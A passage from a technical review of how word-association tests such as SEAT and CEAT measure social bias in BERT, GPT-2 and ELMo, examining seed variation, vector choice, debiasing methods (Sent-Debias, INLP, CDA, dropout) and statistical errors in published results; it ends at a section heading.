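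Whole-sentence and word-in-sentence vectors often gave different results. Six contextual models produced 192 pairs of results, and at least one result was significant in 93 of them: both in 35, only the word vector's in 34, and only the sentence vector's in 24. If the two kinds of result were unrelated, both would be significant in about 21 pairs, so the observed overlap is only a little greater than chance. These counts include ELMo, whose vectors came from the faulty code.

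BERT-base has some of the most striking disagreements:

| Test | d, whole sentence | d, word in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Names by gender, career / family | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics / arts, names by gender | −0.30 | 1.29 |
| Science / arts, gender terms | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Names by race, pleasantness (test 3) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Names by race, pleasantness (test 5) | 0.95 | −0.25 |

Tan and Celis think that sentence vectors obscure bias. The three gender tests in the table fit this view, but test 5 does not, because its association appears only in the sentence vector. They sensibly recommend using both kinds of vector, but a tester who runs both and reports whichever is significant has two chances of a false positive instead of one. The tester also has to choose a layer, and the mathematics and science results in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* change from layer to layer.

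### Names, natural sentences and word pieces

Husse and Spitz also varied the other parts of the design. The next table shows five of their tests on cased BERT-base. The first column of scores uses names (or, for flowers and insects, the ordinary words), bleached templates and the [CLS] vector. Each later column changes one of these choices.

| Test | Original design | Group terms | Reddit sentences | Word vector |
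|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 0.93 | not applicable | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Race, pleasantness | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Gender, career / family | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gender, stereotyped occupations | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.03 |
| White men / Black women, stereotyped traits | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.42 | 1.49 |

No column is consistently the highest. Replacing names with terms such as "man" and "woman" nearly removes the career association but strengthens the occupation association. For gender tests, Husse and Spitz prefer group terms because names also carry information about race and other characteristics. This is a good argument about what the test measures, but it doesn't explain the large drop in the career score. For race tests, they prefer names because few single-word terms exist for the groups.

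They also recommend word vectors over sentence vectors, partly because word vectors give larger effects and more significant results. This is a weak reason on its own, because nobody knows the correct score, and a vector that yields more associations isn't necessarily more accurate. A better reason is that the word-level results for BERT are easier to reproduce. On the five tests that Husse and Spitz share with Tan and Celis, the two teams' word-level scores differ by at most 0.20. On the four sentence-level tests for which they quote an original BERT score, the differences range from 0.33 to 1.39.

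When BERT or GPT-2 splits a name into pieces, using the average of all pieces, the first piece or the last piece can change the result. In Husse and Spitz's career test, these three choices give similar results of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.48. In their test of white men and Black women, which includes names such as Lakisha and Tanisha, they give 1.49, 1.36 and 0.09 for BERT, and −0.52, 0.83 and −0.28 for GPT-2. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice does not seem to affect the biases detected in BERT, but the results of the second test don't support this. The choice seems to matter most where a test uses rare names, which is often where it concerns a minority group.

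Husse and Spitz take the fairly optimistic view that the field's results converge once researchers fix the implementation errors. This looks right for ELMo, whose sentence-level and word-level scores had a correlation of 0.84 across eight tests after the fix. For BERT the correlation was −0.44, so tests with high scores on one kind of vector tended to have low scores on the other. Without two intersectional tests, the BERT correlation would be about 0.43. Eight tests are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these results give no evidence that the two vectors measure the same thing in BERT.

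### Models that differ only in their random seed

All these comparisons use networks that Google or another developer trained once. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) asked what would have happened if the developer had trained BERT again. They trained five uncased BERT-base models and five uncased BERT-large models from scratch, following the original configuration. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determined the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples, but the examples were the same every time.

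They then ran May and colleagues' tests on all ten models, using both the [CLS] vector and the vectors of the inserted words. On many tests the effect size was positive for some seeds and negative for others, and only some of the runs were significant at 0.01. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two models with identical training data and settings. Switching between the [CLS] vector and the word vectors also often changed the result for a single model.

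The models were nevertheless almost equally good at ordinary language tasks. After further training on each task, they had these accuracies (mean and standard deviation over five seeds):

| Task | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive or negative? | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 92.1 ± 0.2 | 92.1 ± 0.3 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 71.3 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 1.8 |

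Nothing in these accuracies would warn a developer that two of the models had opposite SEAT scores.

Aribandi's team also ran two benchmarks based on word probabilities, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. On StereoSet, the base models preferred the stereotype 57.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between seeds. On CrowS-Pairs, a smaller set of sentence pairs, the figure was 57.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and on its 105 examples about religion it was 68.9% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. So results vary between seeds on other tests besides SEAT, and averaging over many examples can hide this variation. On many individual examples, three of the five models favoured one wording and two favoured the other.

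SEAT's p-value doesn't account for any of this variation, because the permutation test only shuffles the targets within one trained network. Suppose that training BERT with five different seeds gives effect sizes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 on a test with 64 sentences in each target set. Two of the five are significant at 0.01, and a researcher who trained only the first model would report a p-value below 0.00001. But the average over seeds is 0.24, and its 95% confidence interval, from about −0.35 to 0.83, includes zero, so the results are no evidence that this way of training BERT tends to produce the stereotype.

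The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. A company that uses one copy of BERT needs to know only about that copy, so variation between seeds is irrelevant to it. A claim about BERT in general, or about the effect of a training method, requires tests of models trained with several seeds. Tan and Celis found fewer associations in the larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 but cautioned against a firm conclusion. With one training run per size, the difference could easily be due to the seed. Even if five seeds all give effects with the same sign, the evidence is limited, because five random signs would all match in one test out of 16 on average.

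Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the specific trained model and testing any new diagnostic on a range of models before relying on it.

### Why training doesn't fix the cosines

The variation between seeds could mean that the networks learned different stereotypes, or that they learned similar ones but stored them in ways that give different cosines. I think the second explanation accounts for a good part of the variation, because sentence and word vectors taken from the same network also give different results, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

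Aribandi and colleagues suggest, roughly, that this is because BERT's training requires only that later steps can extract good predictions from the vectors.

Two networks can make identical predictions and have different SEAT results. Suppose a network's final vectors for "John", "office" and "home" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). "John" has a cosine of 0.71 with both of the other words, so its association score, the difference between the two cosines, is zero. If we triple the first entry of every vector and divide the weights that multiply this entry in the next step by three, the predictions don't change. But the vectors are now (3, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosines are 0.95 and 0.32 and the association score is 0.63.

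During training, BERT used the [CLS] vector mainly to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. A SEAT sentence such as "This is Adam" has no second passage, so the test uses the vector for something quite different from what it was trained to do.

To investigate the instability, Aribandi's team checked whether the sentence vectors for two concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant things, formed separate groups. They clustered the vectors with k-means, which groups nearby points without using their labels, and compared the clusters with the true categories. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance. The accuracy varied erratically between seeds and between stages of training, and many concepts did not form clusters of their own.

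This supports May and colleagues' doubt that each word list represents a coherent concept to the encoder, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing. K-means tends to find the largest differences between vectors, and in SEAT these could be differences between templates. All the sentences beginning "This is" might form one cluster, whatever word follows. Pleasant and unpleasant sentences could still differ in a smaller but consistent way, and SEAT needs only a difference between averages.

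### Crowded vectors and dominant dimensions

Ethayarajh found that BERT's vectors are crowded together. This crowding alone can't hide an association, though it looks like a possible reason for the doubts May and colleagues had about cosine.

Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length C, identical for all sentences, and an individual part of length U at right angles to it. If r is the cosine between two individual parts, the cosine between the full vectors is

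$$\cos=\frac{C^2}{C^2+U^2}+\frac{U^2}{C^2+U^2}\,r$$

With C = 3 and U = 1, the cosine is 0.9 + 0.1r, so all cosines now lie between 0.8 and 1. This crowding changes neither d nor p, because the 0.9 cancels in the association score and the 0.1 makes every score a tenth as large.

A few dominant dimensions are more of a threat. These are positions in the vector whose entries are much larger than the rest, and they do harm if they vary between sentences for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. After scaling every vector to length 1, let g be the entry at one such position. Its contribution to the association score of a target w is exactly

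$$g_w\,(\bar g_A-\bar g_B)$$

where the bars denote averages over the attribute sentences in A and B. The contribution varies between targets only if the targets differ at this position and the averages for A and B differ as well. SEAT could easily meet both conditions, because its two attribute sets can contain different mixtures of templates.

The dominant position distorts the scores of the six names in the earlier worked example. If the career sentences average 0.8 at that position and the family sentences average 0.3, each name's score rises by half of the name's own value there.

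| Name | Original score | Entry at the dominant position | Added to the score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Paul | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Mike | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Amy | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Joan | −0.01 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Lisa | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The men and women have the same average entry at the dominant position, so the gap between their mean scores is still 0.063. But the standard deviation almost doubles, from 0.050 to 0.099, so the effect size falls from 1.26 to 0.64. Six of the 20 splits now match or exceed the observed one, which raises p from 0.10 to 0.30.

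A dominant dimension can also create an association. If all three men had an entry of 0.9 and all three women had 0.5, perhaps because the women's names were rarer in the training text, the gap would grow by 0.2. The permutation test would correctly detect a difference between the two groups of names, but one unrelated to careers.

A tester can check for both problems by putting all positions on the same scale. To do this, the tester passes a large sample of ordinary sentences through the encoder and computes the average and standard deviation of each position. The tester then subtracts these averages from the SEAT vectors, divides by the standard deviations, and repeats the test. A large change in d would suggest that the original score depended on the shared part of the vectors or on a few dominant positions. The adjusted score isn't automatically the right one, because BERT's training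 doesn't require equal scales. But I would trust an association more if it appears with and without the adjustment, and more still if it also appears across several seeds.

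## SEAT results for debiased BERT models

Researchers often use SEAT to compare a model before and after debiasing. For BERT, they usually run the six gender tests from SEAT-6 to SEAT-8b, and many papers report only the average of the six. A debiased model often has few significant results. This could mean that the debiasing worked, that the test can't detect associations in BERT's vectors, or that the associations now run in the opposite direction.

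### Four ways to debias BERT

Sent-Debias, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, subtracts a gender component from every sentence vector. To find this component, they took sentences with a gendered word from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and transcripts of speech, and made a second copy of each with the opposite word ("he" becomes "she"). The encoder turns both copies into vectors, and the method centres each pair on its midpoint, which leaves only the difference between the two. (The formula in their main text subtracts the average of all male or all female vectors instead. That would cancel the very difference the method needs, so it is probably a slip.) Principal component analysis then finds the directions v₁ to vₖ in which these differences are largest, and the method removes them from any new vector h:

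$$\hat h=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

For example, if h is (3, 4) and the only gender direction, v, is (0.8, 0.6), then h · v is 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from h leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is at a right angle to the gender direction.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) also subtracts directions, but it finds them with classifiers. Meade and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of three classes (male words, female words, neither) and trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's class from its BERT vector. INLP removes the part of each vector that the classifier used, then trains a new classifier on what remains, because other directions often still carry information about gender. Meade and colleagues trained 80 classifiers for BERT. If each classifier used a new direction, INLP removed at least 80 of the 768 dimensions.

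The other two methods train the network further. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so a doctor who is "he" in the original is "she" in the copy. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step, and the debiasing version raises that share to try to keep the network from learning unwanted links between words. Meade and colleagues trained each version for 2,000 more steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia.

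### Results for BERT and GPT-2

These are the effect sizes that Meade and colleagues report for the uncased base version of BERT. A star means p < 0.01, and the last row is the average of the absolute effect sizes.

| Test | Original BERT | Sent-Debias | INLP | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT-6 | 0.931* | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.846* | 1.136* |
| SEAT-6b | 0.090 | −0.298 | −0.354 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
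| SEAT-7 | −0.124 | −0.626 | −0.258 | −0.278 | 0.138 |
| SEAT-7b | 0.937* | 0.458* | 0.105 | 1.342* | 1.179* |
| SEAT-8 | 0.783* | 0.413 | 0.187 | 0.831* | 0.879* |
| SEAT-8b | 0.858* | 0.462* | −0.004 | 0.849* | 0.939* |
| Average | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 | 0.722 | 0.765 |

INLP has the lowest average and no significant result, while CDA and dropout have higher averages than the original model. Meade and colleagues suggest that INLP and Sent-Debias do better because they try to remove all gender information from the vectors. But INLP's lack of significant results depends partly on the strict threshold. With 64 sentences on each side, its effect size of 0.317 on SEAT-6 has a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant at 0.05.

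INLP also made BERT worse at predicting missing words. BERT's pseudo-perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, rose from 4.5 to 6.2 with INLP but barely changed with Sent-Debias. Meade and colleagues point out that a model that chose at random would get a perfect score on StereoSet. SEAT has a similar weakness, since vectors that had lost all meaning would tend to give effect sizes near zero. The flowers and insects test would be a useful control, because removing gender should leave that association intact. If it vanishes too, the method has probably damaged the vectors in general.

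CDA and dropout often change the scores by almost the same amount:

| Model and test | Original | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SEAT-7 (mathematics / arts, gender terms) | −0.023 | 0.898 | 0.866 |
| GPT-2, SEAT-7b (the same with names) | 0.002 | 0.874 | 0.873 |
| GPT-2, SEAT-8 (science / arts, gender terms) | −0.224 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| BERT, SEAT-5 (names by race, pleasantness) | 0.887 | 0.418 | 0.417 |
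| BERT, Religion-2 (Christian / Islamic terms, pleasantness) | 1.009 | 0.424 | 0.436 |

The dropout models never saw any swapped words, so word swaps can't explain a change that both methods share. The most likely cause is the extra training on Wikipedia. Not every test shows a shared change (on SEAT-7, CDA moves BERT to −0.278 and dropout moves it to 0.138), but it is common enough that a fair evaluation needs a third model with the same extra training, ordinary dropout and no swaps. The published tables don't include such a model, so we can't tell whether CDA caused the fall in BERT's religion scores or the rise in GPT-2's gender scores.

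Meade and colleagues count the original GPT-2's null results against SEAT, but the retrained versions give a stronger reason to doubt the test. After retraining, three of the six tests were significant, and the average effect size rose from 0.113 to 0.480 with CDA and 0.476 with dropout. The share of stereotyped choices on StereoSet hardly changed, going from 62.65% to 64.02% with CDA and 63.35% with dropout. A modest amount of further training can therefore greatly change a SEAT result while the model's preference for stereotyped wording stays about the same.

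For race, neither subtraction method had much effect on BERT. The average over seven tests started at 0.620 (by coincidence, the same as for gender) and ended at 0.639 with INLP and 0.612 with Sent-Debias. This may be because both methods learned race from six sets of words such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", whereas most of the race tests use given names. However, the gender list has no given names either, and INLP still cut the association of names with careers from 0.931 to 0.317. BERT may represent gender in similar directions for names and for words like "he", but have no equally simple representation of race.

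### Large negative scores without a star

The largest effect by magnitude in the Sent-Debias column is −0.626, on SEAT-7. It has no star for significance, although the smaller effects of 0.458 and 0.462 do, because the test is one-sided and a negative effect can't be significant. With about 70 sentences on each side, an effect of the same size in the predicted direction would have a p-value of about 0.0001. The negative sign means that, in this model, mathematics is more closely associated with female terms than the arts are. The original BERT had a slight association in the same direction (−0.124), and debiasing made it about five times as large.

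Yarrabelly and colleagues report a reversed association on SEAT-6b for Sent-Debias (d = −0.434) but do not star it as significant. They star one of the method's six results at the 0.05 level, but two would be significant in a two-sided test at the same level. Their own debiased model has a d of −0.68 on SEAT-7 with p = 0.99, which they also leave unstarred.

Subtracting a gender component can reverse an association. The reversal has to come from the remaining directions, because the subtraction reduces the gender component exactly to zero. Suppose the gender direction adds 0.05 to the gap between male and female terms, and all other directions together subtract 0.04. The original gap is then 0.01, and removing the gender direction leaves −0.04. (This ignores the rescaling of the vectors to equal length, which also changes the cosines.) A near-zero score before debiasing can therefore result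 from two opposing associations, only one of which the debiasing removes.

Ignoring the sign of an effect size can make a reversed bias look like an improvement. Liang and colleagues also tested BERT after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. In the version fine-tuned to judge film reviews, Sent-Debias changed the effect size on SEAT-7b from 1.153 to −0.755. They mark the second number as less biased because it is closer to zero, but it means that the model now strongly links mathematics with women's names, which is still a gender association. Reporting a two-sided p-value next to the signed effect size would make the reversal clear.

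### Do non-significant results show that SEAT fails on BERT?

Yarrabelly and colleagues conclude that SEAT is "not an effective measure for bias in BERT embeddings", mainly because it finds few significant associations in debiased models. Their table gives these effect sizes, with p-values in brackets and a star for p < 0.05:

| Test | Original BERT | Sent-Debias | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
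| SEAT-6 | 0.477* | −0.090 (0.69) | 0.429* (0.008) |
| SEAT-6b | 0.108 | −0.434 (0.997) | 0.283* (0.03) |
| SEAT-7 | 0.253* | 0.194 (0.12) | −0.68 (0.99) |
| SEAT-7b | 0.254* | 0.193 (0.12) | −0.019* (0.04) |
| SEAT-8 | 0.399* | −0.071 (0.64) | −0.154 (not given) |
| SEAT-8b | 0.636* | 0.54* (0.002) | 0.72 (0.63) |

The p-values in the Sent-Debias column match what the formula linking d to p predicts for sets of roughly 50 to 80 sentences. The last column contains the two impossible pairs of effect size and p-value noted earlier, on SEAT-7b and SEAT-8b. If the effect sizes are right, the p-value should be about 0.55 on SEAT-7b and below 0.001 on SEAT-8b, and the star belongs on SEAT-8b instead of SEAT-7b.

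The significance stars for the original BERT are doubtful too. The effect sizes are identical to those of Liang and colleagues, who gave no p-values. An effect of 0.194 on SEAT-7 has a p-value of 0.12, so an effect of 0.253 on the same test should have one of about 0.06, which is not significant. The same applies to SEAT-7b. The original BERT would then have three significant results instead of five.

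The text also doesn't match the table. It reports no significant SEAT result for the debiased BERT on four of the six tests, but the table has three results without a star for the paper's own method and five for Sent-Debias. Four would be right for the paper's own method if −0.019 were counted as non-significant and the p-value of 0.63 for SEAT-8b were taken at face value, though this explanation is a guess.

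None of these corrections affects the main problem, which is inferring from non-significant results that debiasing worked. Each test would be significant at 0.05 only about 5% of the time if debiasing had removed every association, but also if SEAT couldn't detect BERT's associations at all. Non-significant results from a debiased model therefore aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

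If SEAT couldn't detect associations in BERT's vectors, it would find none in the original BERT either. Even with the doubtful significance stars removed, three of the original model's six results are significant, so SEAT can detect some associations. Stronger reasons to distrust the test on BERT are that its results change with the choice of vector and with the random seed. Yarrabelly and colleagues also mention erratic results when the templates contain more context, but the only evidence they cite is an "Assignment 3".

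They are right about the narrower claim that a non-significant score after debiasing doesn't prove that bias has fallen. Their own method illustrates why SEAT and other measures can diverge. It trains BERT to give similar scores to "he" and "she" when it fills in a missing word, but that training does not act directly on the cosines between sentence vectors. The model's stereotype score on a set of sentences with swapped genders fell from 60.6 to 54.0, where 50 means no preference, while its average absolute effect size on SEAT rose slightly, from 0.354 to 0.381. The method may well have changed the model's predictions without weakening the associations that SEAT measures.

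### Testing whether an association has fallen

The p-values before and after debiasing each compare one effect with zero, so a change from significant to non-significant is not enough to show that the effect shrank. In the results of Meade and colleagues, Sent-Debias lowered BERT's SEAT-8 score from 0.783, which was marked as significant, to 0.413, which was not. If we treat the sentences as independent and the two runs as unrelated, this drop of 0.370 has a standard error of about 0.26, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

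A better test uses the fact that both runs contain the same names. The tester subtracts each name's association score after debiasing from its score before, and then runs the usual permutation test on these changes. The example with six names shows how this works, with invented scores for the debiased model:

| Name | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Paul | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
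| Mike | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Joan | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Lisa | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The gap between the men's and women's means falls from 0.063 to 0.013. Separate permutation tests give p = 0.10 before debiasing and p = 0.40 after it, so neither result is significant. But every man's score moved away from the career words by more than any woman's did. A paired test compares these changes. Only one of the 20 possible splits of the names gives a difference as large as the observed one, so p is 0.05, the lowest possible value with six names. The paired test is more sensitive here because it removes differences between names that appear in both runs, such as John's high score.

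This version tests for a fall in the raw gap in cosines. A method that divided every score by ten would pass easily, although d would stay the same. To test for a fall in d instead, the tester can divide each score by the standard deviation of all the scores in its own run before subtracting. In the example, d falls from 1.26 to 0.47, and the p-value is again 0.05. A paper should say whether it is claiming a fall in the raw gap or in d.

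The test also applies only to the two networks compared. CDA and dropout involve new training, so a general claim about either method requires several seeds. Meade and colleagues ran both methods with three seeds for StereoSet but report only one set of SEAT results.

### Testing whether an association is absent

Evidence of absence requires an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect lies outside the margin, instead of being zero as in the usual test. The tester has to reject both the possibility that the effect is above the margin and the possibility that it is below it. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for d fits entirely within the margin.

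The interval extends about 1.645 × √(2/n) on either side of the observed d, where n is the number of independent items a side. Even a model that scores exactly zero can therefore support only a limited claim:

| Independent items a side | Smallest margin that a score of zero can support |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.29 |
| 136 | 0.20 |

With only eight words on each side, even a measured effect of zero can't rule out a large true effect of 0.8. INLP scores −0.004 on SEAT-8b, which compares eight science words with eight arts words. If the words are the independent items, the interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.82. Treating every sentence as independent, which is too optimistic, narrows it to about −0.31 to 0.30. INLP's 0.317 on SEAT-6 is less reassuring, since even the optimistic interval reaches 0.61.

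These numbers assume the best case, a score of exactly zero. A truly unbiased model would usually score slightly above or below zero and fail a test with so little room for error. For such a model to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 69 independent items per side with a margin of 0.5, or about 430 with a margin of 0.2. The original word lists are far shorter.

The tester has to judge, before seeing the result, what margin makes an effect too small to matter. This judgement can't be made from statistics because it depends on how the model will be used, and neither d nor the raw gap in cosines indicates how large an effect must be to matter for a given use.

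### What the average absolute effect size hides

In 2020, Liang and colleagues compared debiasing methods using the average absolute effect size. The original BERT scored 0.354, a version of their method with simple templates scored 0.298, and the full method with varied natural sentences scored 0.256. Taking absolute values prevents a strong stereotype and a strong reversed association from canceling out, but it also means that the average can't be zero in practice, even for a model with no associations.

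For an unbiased model, d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n), and its average distance from zero is

$$\operatorname{E}|d|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

The average absolute effect size expected by chance is 0.14 with 64 independent sentences a side. If all the sentences about a name have the same score, the effective sample size is only eight a side, and the figure rises to about 0.40. The true figure for a SEAT test with eight names a side is between these two, depending on how similar the sentences about each name are.

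The average of six tests also varies by chance. With 64 independent sentences a side and six unrelated tests, an unbiased model would score above 0.21 about one time in twenty. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports 0.183 for its own method, which is below that limit, as are INLP's 0.204 and the original GPT-2's 0.113. There is no statistical basis for ranking the paper's method ahead of INLP on these scores. The drop from 0.298 to 0.256 in the comparison by Liang and colleagues is also not good evidence that varied sentences work better, though their other experiments with more templates suggest that they do.

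Averaging absolute scores discards their signs. With the signs kept, the six results of Meade and colleagues average 0.579 for the original BERT, 0.127 for Sent-Debias and −0.001 for INLP. So Sent-Debias removed most of the overall bias towards the stereotype, and much of its absolute average of 0.434 comes from reversed associations and variation across the tests. A signed average alone would also be misleading, because scores such as −0.354 and 0.317 nearly cancel, which does not make them harmless. Papers could print all six signed scores, which fit on one line of a table.

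A tester who wants a single number can estimate what average chance would produce by shuffling the names or words in each test, keeping the sentences about each one together, and recalculating the average many times. Tests that share words need the same shuffle because their errors are related. The proper comparison for the debiased model's average is the distribution of these shuffled averages, not zero.

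### Reused baselines in recent papers

Several later papers report only averages. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) translated the gender tests into Maltese and applied four debiasing methods to English and Maltese models. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned BERT with an objective that gives extra weight to the groups of sentences the model predicts worst. Neither paper gives p-values for SEAT, nor does *A Heuristic Perspective*. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) lists effect sizes by test, but it also treats a score closer to zero as indicating less bias.

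The next table shows the average absolute effect size on gender tests for BERT. Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which the model's predictions differ most between male and female words, then trains the model to reduce the difference.

| Method | Meade and colleagues | Galea and Borg | *A Heuristic Perspective* | Gandhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.621 | not given |
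| CDA | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.722 | not given |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 0.538 | 0.765 | not given |
| INLP | 0.204 | not given | 0.204 | not given |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | not given | 0.430 | not given |
| Auto-Debias | not given | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.31 |

*A Heuristic Perspective* (2026) very probably copies its gender baselines from Meade and colleagues. Its gender scores for CDA, dropout and INLP match theirs to three decimal places. The paper states that it ran the baselines with their default settings, but CDA and dropout depend on random training, so a fresh run would almost certainly give at least slightly different results. The race scores differ, with 0.716 for the original BERT instead of 0.620, so they must come from another source or another set of tests. Copying is legitimate if the paper acknowledges it, but the new method and the baselines may then have been evaluated with different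 software.

SEAT results for the same model differ between papers. Dropout raised BERT's average by 0.145 in one study and lowered it by 0.082 in another. Auto-Debias scored 0.31, 0.671 or 0.772 depending on the paper, a much wider range than most of the improvements these papers report. Results for the original BERT also vary. Liang and colleagues reported an average of 0.354, which is lower than the 0.434 that Meade and colleagues found after applying Sent-Debias.

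Galea and Borg also incorrectly report that CDA lowered the SEAT scores of the English and Maltese models. The scores of three models did fall, but BERT's average rose from 0.620 to 0.752. Without p-values or a test of the change, readers can't tell whether BERT's rise is less reliable than the drop from 0.530 to 0.460 for the Maltese model BERTu.

Gandhi and colleagues' main baseline is BERT after ordinary fine-tuning on about 157,000 sentences that mention gender, race or religion. Its average scores are 0.62 for gender, 0.62 for race and 0.49 for religion, which match to two decimal places the scores Meade and colleagues reported for the original BERT. Fine-tuning on a larger dataset changed all three, to 0.84, 0.76 and 0.61, so an exact match after fine-tuning on the smaller one would be very unlikely. If the baseline scores are those of the original model, the comparison can't separate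 the effect of the new objective (which scored 0.25, 0.40 and 0.22) from the effect of fine-tuning on those sentences. The number of runs is also unclear, because the main text describes a single fine-tuning run for each method, while the appendix describes an average over five seeds.

*A Heuristic Perspective* also reports SEAT scores for Self-Debias, and they are identical to the original BERT's (0.621 for gender and 0.716 for race). Self-Debias uses a prompt to make the model produce discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability when the model generates its actual answer. This never changes the vectors, so it can't change the SEAT scores, and Meade and colleagues left Self-Debias out of their SEAT evaluation for this reason. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which use word probabilities, they found it the strongest of their five methods. A reader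 who sees only the SEAT table would conclude that Self-Debias does nothing. The table should show a dash for it, as it already does for other methods that don't apply.

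## Other designs for testing associations in contextual vectors

Several alternatives to SEAT keep its word lists but change another part of the test, such as the sentences, the measure of association or the statistics. Most of them fix a fault in SEAT, but they often still use the same small number of words.

### Natural sentences instead of templates

SEAT's results depend on a few templates that are unlike most ordinary text. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced them with real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws these sentences from a collection of 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. For each WEAT word, the tester randomly picks one sentence containing it and takes the word's contextual vector from that sentence. The tester then calculates the usual effect size from these vectors. Guo and Caliskan repeated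 the draw 10,000 times per test, so the vector for "John" might come from a comment about football in one draw and a comment about a divorce in the next.

The result is a distribution of effect sizes, which shows how much an association varies with context. To summarise it, CEAT borrows a random-effects model from meta-analysis, where researchers use it to combine studies whose true effects may differ. Each draw counts as a study. The combined effect size (CES) is a weighted mean of the N effect sizes dᵢ:

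$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum v_i d_i}{\sum v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here Vᵢ represents the uncertainty within a draw, and σ²_between represents real variation from one draw to another. With Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ, the model estimates this variation as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{Q-(N-1)}{\sum W_i-\sum W_i^2/\sum W_i},\qquad Q=\sum W_i d_i^2-\frac{(\sum W_i d_i)^2}{\sum W_i}$$

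or as zero if Q is below N − 1. The standard error and p-value are then

$$SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum v_i}},\qquad p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\text{CES}|}{SE}\right)\right]$$

The p-value is two-sided, so unlike SEAT's it can detect reversed associations.

Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with sentences drawn separately for each model and once with the same sentences for all four models. The table gives both results in that order, and all have p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

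| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| Names by race, pleasantness (test 3) | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| Names by gender, career / family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
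| Science / arts, gender terms | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least. But GPT-2 also associates flowers with pleasantness only very weakly, and it apparently associates pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments. Because GPT-2 fails these two controls, its lower bias scores don't establish that it lacks stereotypes.

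The denominator of d, the standard deviation of the scores, may be part of the explanation. Each draw uses one sentence per word, so variation between contexts increases this standard deviation. In the earlier example with six names, the gap was 0.063 and the standard deviation was 0.050. If context added independent variation of 0.10 to each score, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.11 and d would fall from 1.26 to about 0.56, with no change in the gap. GPT-2's vectors vary more with context than those of the other models, so CEAT would tend to give it smaller effects even if its average associations were equally strong.

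They also found their largest effects for groups defined by both race and gender, such as a CES of 1.51 for Mexican American women in ELMo. The tests for these groups use traits that people had named as stereotypes of each group, whereas the race tests use general pleasant and unpleasant words. The larger effects could therefore come from better-matched word lists.

### Ten thousand draws of the same words

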